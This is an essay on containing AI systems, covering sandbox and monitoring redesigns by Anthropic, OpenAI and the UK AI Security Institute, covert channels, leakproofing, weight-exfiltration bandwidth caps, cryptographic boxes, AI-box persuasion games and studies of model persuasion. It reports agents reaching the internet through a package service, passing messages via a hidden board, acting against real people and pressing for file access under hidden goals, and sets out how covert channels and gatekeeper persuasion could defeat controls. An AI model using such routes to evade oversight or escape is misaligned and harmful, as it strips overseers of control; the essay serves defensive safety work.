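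Many users of Claude Cowork can't tell a harmless command from a destructive one, so Anthropic gave it a virtual machine whose limits don't depend on users approving commands. The user chooses which folder to connect, and can make it read-only or allow changes but no deletions. Two of the six main protections operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would hold even if Claude gained complete control inside the machine.

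At first the whole agent ran in that virtual machine, including the loop that passes text to the model and receives its commands, so Cowork stopped working entirely whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop outside and kept code execution inside, so Claude can now help the user fix a failed start. It also moved out the locally installed connectors that link Claude to other programs, partly because some had to work with software on the host.

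Anthropic thinks moving the loop weakens security very little, since the virtual machine still restricts the files and network that Claude's code can use. That seems right for the code, but the safety of the connectors now depends on the judgement of whoever installs them, as with other software on the computer.

Anthropic advises other developers to be wary of the parts they build themselves. Hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp have been dependable in its products, while the proxy it built failed. OpenAI's experience qualifies this advice, because its package service was another company's product. A component probably becomes trustworthy through many years of being attacked as a security barrier, as hypervisors have been.

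### What OpenAI and the AI Security Institute changed

Tests of hacking ability need a stronger box than most products do, because they usually run without the filters. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI set out a design that assumes any single part may fail, including through a flaw nobody yet knows about. High-risk code must run in virtual machines. Two independent sets of network controls restrict the code, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding computing cluster. OpenAI intends that neither the code nor a compromised service can change them.

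OpenAI does not allow high-risk code any direct or indirect route to the internet. If a task needs web material, the code can use a service that supplies saved copies. Other research work may also fetch live pages through that service, but only after OpenAI has reviewed the individual case. The company is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that its sandboxes can reach. It is also developing tools that use its own models to regularly look for weaknesses in these defences.

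OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors continuously inspect the model's internal activity as it produces text and pass possible problems to slower automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system flags something concerning. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the work.

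An agent could therefore keep running for about an hour after the system flags it, even if everyone meets these targets. That is fast enough to interrupt an intrusion that takes days, but it may be too slow for one that takes minutes. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when staff don't respond. It has also written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

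These measures use computing power and slow development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers, or one extra chip for every five that run agents. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In mid-August, it had yet to move many tasks involving its Astra model to the new environments.

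The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, deliberately gave agents internet access to match the tools a human attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents took action against real people and organisations. AISI stressed that no model had escaped a sandbox and that allowing internet access had been common practice in such tests. Even a flawless sandbox would not have prevented these actions if it had the same permissions.

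AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports three changes: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a reassessment of how the institute designs tests and their environments. With support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's authority on computer security, AISI was ready to resume most of its evaluations by the start of October.

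The redesign matters because testers must choose between realism and containment when a test needs the open internet. They can sometimes avoid that choice by copying the websites a task requires, although an agent may behave differently if it notices that they are copies.

There is no agreed standard for any of this yet. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially now that risks emerge while a model is still in development. AISI hopes to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards, but does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

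### What became of the 2017 guidelines

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) recommended much of this. It advised developers to combine different types of existing tools, because tools of the same type tend to have similar limitations. It also recommended placing intrusion detectors in the outer layers, where an AI would find them harder to notice or disable. OpenAI's independent network controls follow the same approach, as do the decoys it is adding to its systems to reveal an agent that goes where it shouldn't.

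In 2017, Babcock and colleagues distinguished technical tripwires, which react to events such as a program running in the wrong place, from semantic tripwires, which react to the content of an AI's thoughts or plans. They didn't think it feasible to design semantic tripwires then, because most of the algorithms a future AI would use did not exist yet. Current models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, and OpenAI now uses monitors as a form of semantic tripwire, checking that reasoning for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards.

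Babcock and colleagues also worried that developers would ignore or disable a tripwire that seemed to give false alarms. OpenAI's rule addresses this danger by requiring staff to pause the work unless they can show that a serious alarm is false. But a false alarm that nobody can resolve in time will stop real research, which gives staff a reason to want a less sensitive monitor.

Current boxes are fairly weak by the standards of Babcock and colleagues' guidelines. The guidelines class virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes as light containment, and real-time outside supervision, tested with drills, as medium. OpenAI's strictest arrangements are therefore light containment with some medium measures.

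Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes any heavy containment for its agents, such as running the AI as an encrypted computation. An agent restricted to yes-or-no answers, another heavy measure, could not repair a web shop. Babcock and colleagues predicted that competition would rule out heavy measures because any developer who adopted them would fall behind. OpenAI's store of saved web pages is a compromise between an air gap and an open connection.

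Developers have mostly abandoned the advice to hide information from the AI. In their guidelines, Babcock and colleagues suggested withholding books on psychology and computer security, as well as manuals for the AI's own hardware and software. They considered this practical because researchers control everything a contained AI learns from. Current models learn from enormous collections of text that cover all these subjects, and a programming agent needs much of that knowledge for its work.

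Even the details of a single test are hard to hide from the agent being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to conceal where the agent was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

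The guidelines also assumed that very few people would interact with the AI directly, so a laboratory could screen and train them all. Companies now sell agents to the general public. Anthropic therefore gave Cowork a virtual machine, which imposes a fixed limit where the guidelines relied on trained staff.

Perhaps the largest change is that the AI itself is often outside the sandbox. Babcock and colleagues pictured it inside, running on many connected computers with graphics processors, which need deeper access to a machine than ordinary programs have. They weren't sure how best to secure these chips, and suggested checking and limiting the requests that programs could send to them. Today's developers largely avoid this problem by enclosing only the computer that carries out the model's commands. The model's output passes through other software before it reaches the sandbox, so that software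 becomes part of the boundary. OpenAI now also requires stronger isolation for that software wherever processing a model's output could compromise it.

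## Can a box stop every leak of information?

A computer with no network connection still gives off information. It returns answers, takes a certain time to produce each one, uses power and slows down other programs on the same hardware. Someone who can observe any of these may learn something about the program inside. A perfect box would have to block paths that nobody designed for communication, as well as the ones engineers know about. Computer scientists began working on this problem in the 1970s, with ordinary programs in mind.

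### Lampson's confinement problem

Suppose a company rents a program to calculate its taxes. The program needs the company's accounts, and the program's owner might want to see them too. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could let such a program work on private data and be sure that it passed nothing to its owner. Unlike a calculation error, which leaves wrong figures as evidence, a leak generally leaves no sign.

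Lampson assumed the operating system could stop the program from opening files it had no permission to read. He worried about data the customer had deliberately given the program, and he sorted the ways that data could leak into three kinds of channel.

A storage channel is any place where the confined program can write and someone outside can read, such as a file that outlasts the job. The secret message board that OpenAI's agents used in 2026 would count as one.

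A legitimate channel can carry more information than it should. In Lampson's example, the owner has to receive a copy of the bill, so the program could encode some of the customer's data in the amount. A strict format for bills would cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, but cutting it to zero takes much more work.

A covert channel is an unintended path that carries information. For example, a program can alternate between heavy and light use of the processor, which changes the speed of the whole machine, and another program on that machine can detect the changes. The signal may be very faint, but information theory shows that a suitable code will get a message through reliably, though slowly, as long as the effect is not exactly zero.

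Covert channels are difficult to repair because, according to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, they are typically side effects of trusted software working properly. Lecture notes from Portland State University (2007) trace them to shared resources and add that more efficient sharing brings more risk. This is one reason separate hardware makes a stronger box than a container.

The simplest solution to Lampson's problem is total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson rejected this as impractical because a program can leak information even through routine requests to the operating system. He proposed instead that any program a confined program calls must either be trustworthy or be confined as well. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package service that was neither trustworthy nor confined.

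Lampson also required a confined program to be memoryless, so that it could not collect data in one session and hand it over in another. The Alignment Forum's encyclopaedia entry *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists the same idea for AI, as periodic memory resets. A model whose weights stay fixed already retains nothing from a session after it ends, but many products now give it notes or files that persist between sessions.

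Lampson proposed letting the customer decide in advance what legitimate and covert channels would carry. The customer works out the bill from published prices, and the operating system holds the program to a prescribed pattern of activity, if necessary by slowing it down or generating pointless disk traffic. Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing covert channels carried a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty", as quoted in lecture slides from Purdue University. One approach was to give each program an artificial clock that depended only on its own activity, but Lipner doubted this would work because users can tell the time by other means.

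Lampson offered an easier alternative for customers who could tolerate some leakage, which was to limit how much information a covert channel could carry. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. An engineer can therefore estimate how much information each known channel can carry, but can't prove that there are no others.

Unlike Lampson's program, a lone boxed AI has no owner outside who knows how its messages are encoded and is waiting for them. Varying the processor load does the AI little good if nobody is trying to read the signal. The danger is greater when many copies of a model share equipment, because each copy could receive another's signals. The other obvious receiver is the gatekeeper, who reads the AI's messages on purpose.

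### Chalmers and the leakproof world

In a 2010 essay, the philosopher David Chalmers discussed the "singularity", a rapid growth of machine intelligence in which AI systems design ever better successors. He suggested that people first create such systems inside simulated worlds, where they could act freely without affecting ours. In the ideal case, which he called the leakproof singularity, the laws of the simulated world would prevent any action inside it from letting anything out.

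Chalmers then argued that this ideal is either impossible or pointless. An AI that has no effect on people is of no use to them, so they must at least observe it, and then information leaves the simulation and influences them. Because the observers also control the exits, a system that can communicate with them may find something to say that makes them open one. Chalmers thought that a mind far beyond ours would certainly succeed if it wanted to leave. Even without communicating, a system that understood human psychology might be able to behave in a way that led its observers to release it.

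So the designers would also have to stop information from leaking in. They could not talk to the system or give it human writing, and they would have to remove every quirk that might reveal that its world was designed. Chalmers expected a superintelligence to find clues anyway.

It is hard to dispute that observing a boxed system lets information out. Whether that information is enough for an escape depends on how much gets out, who sees it and what they can do. A guard who sees only a red or green lamp and has no key poses less of a risk than an engineer who reads long reports and can change the network settings. Chalmers was confident that the information would be enough because he imagined a mind with almost unlimited insight into people, but he gave no estimate of how much such a mind could do with a single bit.

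He still saw a use for simulated worlds. For early systems only somewhat more capable than people, he thought it reasonable to expect at least an initial period of safe observation, and he judged a virtual world almost certainly safer than a robot body. If the systems turned out to be benign, people could lower the barriers in stages. If not, people could slow the simulation down while they worked on something else. He hesitated to recommend switching it off because the systems inside might be conscious.

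One of his designs resembles current practice. To save computing power, the simulation could have simple physics while the AI's mind ran as a separate process. A system that explored such a world would not find its own "brain" there, so it would have trouble modifying it. A programming agent is in a similar situation when its commands run in a sandbox and its model runs on other servers. But developers of language models can't keep information about people away from the AI, and they can't follow the similar advice in the 2017 guidelines either.

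### Yampolskiy's levels of restriction

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replied to Chalmers by treating leaks as an engineering problem. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2012) formally defines the AI confinement problem, reviews existing solutions and proposes a protocol for a more secure enclosure. The protocol has levels of restriction on communication, so the keepers can decide how much usefulness to give up. Yampolskiy claimed only that the protocol "might delay" harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from it.

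Yampolskiy's example of a safe question is which of two candidate cures for cancer researchers should test first, when choosing the wrong one would delay them by three years. He considered this safe because the researchers think either answer equally likely, they could have picked one without help, and the answer fits into a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message. The AI can't add a candidate of its own. If it lies, the researchers lose three years, as they might have by tossing a coin. He suggested that a group of experts review each question before anyone asked it.

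This is a good but limited answer to Chalmers. It shows that a box can leak information by design and still leave the AI very little control over what people do. But this approach makes the AI much less useful, because somebody has to reduce each problem to a few acceptable options first, and for many problems that is most of the work. Later sections cover systems designed only to answer questions.

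Yampolskiy did not think the protocol would hold forever. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he described boxing and other forms of capability control as at best a temporary measure for a superintelligence. He deliberately studied the worst case, a superintelligence that improves itself, and left easier cases for later work.

### How much can an answer carry?

If the AI must choose its reply from *k* fixed options, the reply carries at most log₂(*k*) bits, which is one bit for a yes-or-no answer, two for a choice among four options, and just under ten for a choice among 1,000. A page of 3,000 characters, stored as plain text, takes up 24,000 bits. English is repetitive, so the page's information content is lower, but it is still thousands of times that of a yes-or-no answer.

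The formula counts only the options the keepers thought of. Suppose the AI may answer "yes" or "no" at any moment within a minute, and an observer can tell one second from the next. The AI then has 2 × 60 = 120 distinguishable replies, so one reply can carry up to 6.9 bits. Most of that capacity is in the timing, which is a covert channel. If the AI may also decline to answer, silence is one more option. Following Lampson, the keepers could hold every reply until the minute is over and treat silence as a "no", which brings the capacity back to one bit.

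The amount of information an AI can leak also grows with each answer. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million different messages, so limiting each answer does little without also limiting the number of questions. Separate sessions help only if the AI can't coordinate its answers between them.

The harm an answer can do depends on the decision it informs, not only on its length in bits. One bit is trivial if it only settles which of two vetted experiments to run first, but very serious if it answers "Is this reactor safe to start?" The keepers have to limit which decisions depend on an answer, as well as how long the answer is.

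### Weights are easier to hold than passwords

Limits on capacity work best for protecting something large. Redwood Research's 2024 proposal, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, starts from the fact that model weights are enormous files, unlike most secrets defenders protect. Engineers might be able to cap the total data leaving a company's servers so tightly that even an attacker in full control of them could not get the weights out.

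The size of current weights is uncertain because companies rarely publish it. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the governance team of a research institute, puts the weights of a leading model at "hundreds of GB or more", while Anthropic refers to "multi-terabyte" weights. The time that a file takes to leave is its size divided by the permitted rate:

| What leaves | Size | At 10 megabytes a second | At 10 kilobytes a second |
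|---|---|---|---|
| A long password | 32 bytes | 3 millionths of a second | 3 thousandths of a second |
| A long novel | 1 megabyte | 0.1 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Weights of a smaller model | 300 gigabytes | 8 hours | 11 months |
| Weights of a larger model | 1 terabyte | 28 hours | 3.2 years |

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that weights can be compressed, so the times for weights are upper estimates. Even so, the slower limit turns a theft that could be over in a day or so into a project that defenders have many chances to notice.

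The cap doesn't have to delay a theft for years if the theft can be detected sooner. Suppose a company can count on detecting a theft within a week. At a limit of about 390 kilobytes a second, one terabyte would take a month to transfer, so the thief would have less than a quarter of the file when the company detected the theft.

The same bandwidth limits that help protect the weights do almost nothing to protect small secrets, and little to stop the AI from influencing its gatekeeper. To keep a 32-byte password inside for a year, engineers would have to restrict the box to about one character every eleven days. An adult who reads 250 words a minute takes in roughly 25 bytes a second, so a limit of 10 kilobytes a second is some 400 times too high to slow down a conversation.

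Capping total output is also difficult for a commercial service. A service that sends out a billion answers a day, at four kilobytes each, releases four terabytes daily, so the cap would have to be higher than the size of the weights for the service to keep working. Redwood Research hoped that a company could serve customers normally under an output cap, but presented this only as a possibility. The method looks more promising for computers that store weights or run experiments, which have less reason to send much data outside.

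### Who uses such limits?

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, along with more than 100 other security measures. The controls limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold the model's weights, and unusual traffic can trigger a block. Anthropic hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken through most other defences would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before being detected.

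The work had a side benefit, because Anthropic first had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. In the accompanying technical report, the company called the control experimental and a step towards networks with no outside connection, which it thought might eventually be necessary to protect model weights.

The limits were still in place in 2026. In its April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic claimed only that they make a large theft slower and easier to detect. It rated its weight security, other blocking measures and after-the-fact monitoring together as "weak" protection against the model copying out its own weights. Anthropic relied more on evidence that the model was unlikely to try, and on the limited harm it expected if the model succeeded.

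ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the next report, lists bandwidth limits among ten controls on the weights. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but removed them from the public version, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits have known weaknesses. The controls are not meant to stop nation-state attackers or sophisticated insiders.

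It is harder to tell whether other developers cap how much data may leave. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) covers the restrictions that OpenAI tightened in August, which govern where data may go, not how much may leave. A company might also use a cap without announcing it, so the lack of a public mention is weak evidence that it has none.

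### Running an AI inside encryption

These limits apply to channels that engineers have already identified. Cryptography offers a way to deal with unidentified channels too, at least while the AI is running. The researcher Paul Christiano described the idea in a 2010 forum post, a year after Craig Gentry found the technique it needs.

A computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it, so ordinary encryption doesn't protect a file while it is being used. Fully homomorphic encryption removes that step. Gentry (2010) explains in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* that a worker without the secret key can do complicated processing on data without being able to see it. The result is also encrypted, and only someone with the key can read it.

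Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposed encrypting an entire AI and running it in that form. The host computer runs the AI but handles only what looks like random numbers. When the AI has finished, the host applies an automatic test to the answer, which is still encrypted. The key holder then decrypts a single bit that shows whether the answer passed, and decrypts the answer itself only if it passed.

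The argument for the box's security is a proof by contradiction. Suppose that running the encrypted AI had some detectable effect on the outside world that running a harmless encrypted program would not have. An observer could then use the effect to tell which program the host was running. But the encryption is supposed to make the two programs impossible to tell apart with any feasible amount of computing. If the encryption is sound, there can be no such effect, whether through processor load, heat or a channel nobody has thought of. This part of the system therefore avoids Lampson's difficulty of having to list every channel.

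The main obstacle is speed. Christiano called the known schemes "very inefficient" but expected them to improve. One hopeful guess in later discussions was that an encrypted program might run ten times slower on twenty times as many processors, using 200 times as much processor time. Larger slowdowns would rule out most uses. If encryption made a model 10,000 times slower, an answer that normally takes a minute would take about a week.

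*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) still describes homomorphic encryption as "extremely slow" and objects that the encryption's security depends on unproved mathematical assumptions. The paper recommends secure multi-party computation, a technique from the 1980s that splits the program among several computers.

The splitting relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. To hide the number 5, the secret's owner picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line 5 + 3*x*. One computer gets the line's height at *x* = 1, which is 8, another gets its height at *x* = 2, which is 11, and a third gets its height at *x* = 3, which is 14. Any two of them could work out the line and recover the 5, but one point is compatible with every possible secret. (Real systems use a finite set of numbers, so that each secret stays equally likely.) The computers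 can add two hidden numbers by adding their points. Multiplying the points turns the line into a curve, and the computers have to exchange messages to get back to a line. With addition and multiplication, they can run any program.

In a demonstration on the Game of Life, a simple grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, the split version ran about three times slower than the ordinary one. That is encouraging, but a large AI model would require far more computation and communication. The proof also assumes that all the computers follow the protocol and have private connections to each other. If two of the three combine their data, they can recover the secret, so the scheme's security depends on how well people keep the machines apart rather than on an assumption about mathematics.

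Neither technique suits an agent that has to work with the outside world. Someone would have to decrypt each command before it could take effect, and each decryption would let some information out of the box.

Even for a single question, Christiano's box can still leak some information. The length of the encrypted program is visible to the host, which is probably harmless because the engineers choose that length. The computer that holds the secret key could be a more serious source of leaks, because its calculations give off physical traces that a sufficiently capable AI might use to recover the key. Christiano suggested stronger cryptography for this step, but the key must still stay well away from the host.

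The automatic test is a bigger weakness. Christiano's original plan was for the boxed AI to design a new AI that would pass a test of friendliness. Critics replied that nobody knew how to write such a test, especially one that would be reliable for a design from a hostile superintelligence. Christiano agreed that certifying friendliness was probably very hard, and suggested using the box for the narrower task of solving problems with a single correct answer that a computer can check.

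Finding the prime factors of a very large number is a problem of this kind. There is only one set of factors, and a computer can check it by multiplication. Only that set will pass, so the AI cannot hide a message in an answer that passes.

Most useful tasks leave the AI more freedom in how it answers. If 1,024 different answers would pass the test, the AI can send ten bits by choosing among them. A bug in a web shop's code has far more than 1,024 correct repairs. The key holder could remove the choice by demanding the shortest correct repair, but proving that no shorter one exists may be harder than fixing the bug.

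## Could a boxed AI persuade someone to let it out?

Even a box with no covert channels has a gatekeeper who reads the AI's answers and may decide to release it. The evidence on how often an AI would persuade a determined gatekeeper comes from a role-playing game that began in 2002 and from recent controlled experiments on how well language models persuade people.

### Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment

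Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, kept meeting people who thought boxing would work because they would refuse to release the AI. He replied that if an AI were far more intelligent than people, it would make them want to release it. They couldn't imagine anything it could say to make them want that, so he offered to play the AI himself.

In the game, two people talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. One plays the boxed AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, who may decide beforehand never to give in. If the gatekeeper holds out, the AI player pays a small sum. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean in July, with $20 at stake, and both gatekeepers let him out.

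Those two games had no agreed rules apart from secrecy and the minimum length. Yudkowsky then wrote a fuller set. The AI player may promise or threaten anything within the story but nothing in real life. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so typing the words by mistake doesn't count. Gatekeepers may be as stubborn or illogical as they like, and may drop out of character, but they must keep talking and can't consult real friends. If a gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the players pretend that a week has passed. The AI player also decides the result of any test in the story, so a gatekeeper who receives a cure for cancer can't announce that it killed the patients.

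Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree. Yudkowsky didn't want sceptics to read the winning argument and conclude that it wouldn't have worked on them.

People later offered him much higher stakes, such as $5,000 if he could persuade them. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports playing three such games, winning the first and losing the other two. He then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. In total, he got out in three of five games.

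### Later games

A LessWrong entry credits Justin Corwin with 26 games, played with no time limit against gatekeepers Corwin had approached. Corwin got out in many of them but not all, and the entry gives no exact count.

More is known about the games played by Tuxedage, a LessWrong member who lost a first game as the AI and then beat a gatekeeper called SoundLogic in 2013. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports that Tuxedage had changed the rules so that gatekeepers had to consider every argument and couldn't do anything else during the game. After thinking it over, SoundLogic no longer stood by the decision to release the AI. The release of a real AI may be impossible to undo, so the AI might only need to change someone's mind briefly.

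Tuxedage lost the next two games, which lasted two and a half hours and five hours. Each gatekeeper paid $300 to play and would have paid $750 after releasing the AI. Before the games, one gatekeeper, Alexei, put Tuxedage's chance of winning at 2 percent and the other put it below 1 percent, while Tuxedage put it at 90 and 85 percent. Afterwards, both gatekeepers said they had come close to giving in. Tuxedage later won again and announced a record of three wins and three losses. That record seems to include a win as gatekeeper, which would leave two wins in five games as the AI.

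Other players have published results from single games. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game with no money at stake, in which the gatekeeper released an AI played by someone who lived in the same home. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

### How much do the games prove?

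Yudkowsky called his results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. Even if his five games were a random sample, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. He won the first two games, which had small stakes, and only one of the three with large stakes. This is weak evidence that money helps gatekeepers resist, because if his three wins had fallen in random order among the five games, he would have won the first two 30 percent of the time.

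The players were also far from a random sample. Yudkowsky's policy in 2002 was to play only against people who favoured boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. Tuxedage chose gatekeepers by how much they would pay. Most players came from a small online community that takes arguments about AI unusually seriously, and some may have wanted an interesting game more than they wanted to win. Tuxedage's gatekeepers knew that any winnings would go to MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, so losing may not have bothered them much. Players may be less likely to write up dull games. Alexei had expected to find many winners but found only three people who had won as the AI.

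Because the transcripts are secret, outsiders can't tell whether an AI player won through a good argument, a weakness in the rules or a gatekeeper's wish to be helpful. They also can't use the games to train better gatekeepers.

Other features of the game could bias the results in either direction. The game may understate the risk because a human plays the AI. A superintelligence would presumably argue better, and a real AI could offer a real cure and keep trying for months. But the game may also overstate the risk, because the gatekeeper knows that releasing a human player will harm nobody, whereas a real gatekeeper might fear a catastrophe. The rules also forbid the gatekeeper to wait overnight or ask colleagues, as someone in a real laboratory obviously could.

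In the games, some people who felt sure they would never release the AI chose to release it within a few hours. Being unable to imagine a persuasive argument is therefore poor evidence that none exists, as Alexei also concluded, despite winning. The games don't show how often a trained gatekeeper would give in, or that a superintelligence would always succeed. Tuxedage's forecasts suggest that the players' own impressions are unreliable too. Tuxedage put the chances of winning two games at 90 and 85 percent and lost both, which would happen only about 1.5 percent of the time if those forecasts were accurate.

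### How persuasive are language models?

Researchers can now test real AI systems on thousands of people. The most thorough comparison with skilled humans is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or a model. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

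Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's ratings by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, while the models moved them by about 13 points. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for hours and stood to win up to £1,000. Coaching them with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

In another experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence over the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

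When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

Persuading people to act may differ from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition with their name and email address. The models raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came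 mainly from people who already did.

A gatekeeper has a reason to resist persuasion, which most participants in these experiments did not. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that situation in a quiz experiment with 1,242 people. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers and knew that their partner's input might not be helpful. The partner, either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. When the partner argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 45.7 percent of the time with Claude and 35.4 percent with a human. Some would have chosen it anyway, so these figures overstate the partners' influence, but the difference of about 10 points suggests that Claude misled people more effectively.

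The experiment most like boxing involved permission to access files. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make decisions with the help of an AI that sometimes had a hidden goal. In one scenario, a programming agent helped set up a website while secretly seeking access to the user's whole home folder. In the others, the AI pushed a weaker job candidate, a riskier business plan or a worse investment. Across all four scenarios, people made the decision the AI wanted 65.4 percent of the time.

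Such results depend heavily on the setting. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) compared conversations with Google's Gemini 3 Pro to cards presenting one-sided information, using 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The model was more effective than the cards on most measures for public policy and finance, but the results for health were mixed. In one health condition, it was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs people already held. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries, so a laboratory can't assume that a test on one group of people applies to its own gatekeepers.

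### From an opinion to a guarded decision

None of these experiments tested a trained gatekeeper with orders to keep an AI in a box. Someone who moves 13 points towards a policy proposal gives up very little, while a gatekeeper who releases an AI breaks an explicit rule, may lose their job and may endanger other people. Gatekeepers also know in advance what they must refuse, and can say no without winning the argument. The opinion results alone are therefore weak evidence that a model could persuade a gatekeeper to release it.

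If, as the petition results suggest, conversation mainly prompts action from people who already sympathise, an AI could succeed with a gatekeeper who already thought the rules were too strict or the AI was being mistreated, without having to convert a hostile one. A laboratory therefore has reason to ask what its gatekeepers believe before they start, as well as how firmly they promise to refuse.

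An average effect is also a poor guide to how the most persuadable person would respond. Suppose an AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a forbidden permission in any one conversation. If it has 1,000 independent conversations a day, its chance of succeeding at least once in a month is about 95 percent. Yudkowsky's AI player had a few hours with one gatekeeper, while a commercial model may have millions of users who can grant it some kind of access.

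Claude Code's users approved nearly everything it asked for, so many of them aren't really acting as gatekeepers, and an agent might not need to persuade them. The file-access scenario is closer to this than to the AI-box game, because the participants wanted a website and giving permission seemed to be part of getting one. Real pressure on a gatekeeper may likewise come as an ordinary request that makes the work easier.

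### Defences for gatekeepers

An obvious defence is to require several people to agree to the release. Yudkowsky suggested testing this with a committee in which everyone, or a majority, must consent. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND, an American research organisation, regard persuasion as an uncertain form of attack that such rules can make much less likely to succeed. They start from the view that even a superintelligence would be subject to the limits of physics, computation and information theory.

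It matters a great deal how many gatekeepers must agree to let the AI out. Suppose an AI has an independent 20 percent chance of persuading each of five gatekeepers. If all five must agree, it gets out about once in 3,000 attempts. If any one of them can open the box alone, it gets out 67 percent of the time, and adding gatekeepers makes escape more likely. As with layers of software, the chances aren't really independent. Gatekeepers who have been persuaded will try to persuade the others, so requiring unanimity protects less than this calculation suggests.

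A laboratory can also ensure that nobody who talks to the AI has the authority or the means to release it. In Yudkowsky's game, the gatekeeper talks to the AI and has sole power to release it. With those roles separated, the AI would have to persuade one person to persuade another, who could ask for evidence and take time to think. The separation has to cover everyone who can physically reach the AI. In an example from Yudkowsky's rules, a night janitor with a mobile phone could let it out if security is lax.

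Short, fixed answers limit how much the AI can argue, as well as the capacity of the channel. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a mild version of this in the debate experiments. The models normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly. Restricting them to about 50 words and making them wait about a minute and a half removed their advantage over the coached human debaters, but they still moved opinions by nearly 10 points. A menu of a few permitted answers would be much safer than short free text, because it leaves no room to make a case.

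Proponents of containment also suggest rotating gatekeepers so that no one spends long with the AI. The evidence is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective when they come from someone the reader already knows, which supports rotation. But Liu and colleagues found that Claude became less persuasive over repeated interactions, apparently because people learned that it was unreliable. Their study used a ten-question quiz, so it is weak evidence about months of work. A new gatekeeper would lack that experience of the AI's unreliability, but each shift could pass on a record of its false or suspicious statements.

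A compulsory delay might help more than rotation. SoundLogic had second thoughts after the game, and the opinions in the debate experiments mostly reverted. If a release took effect only after a week, and any gatekeeper could cancel it during that time without giving a reason, a brief change of mind would no longer be enough to free the AI.

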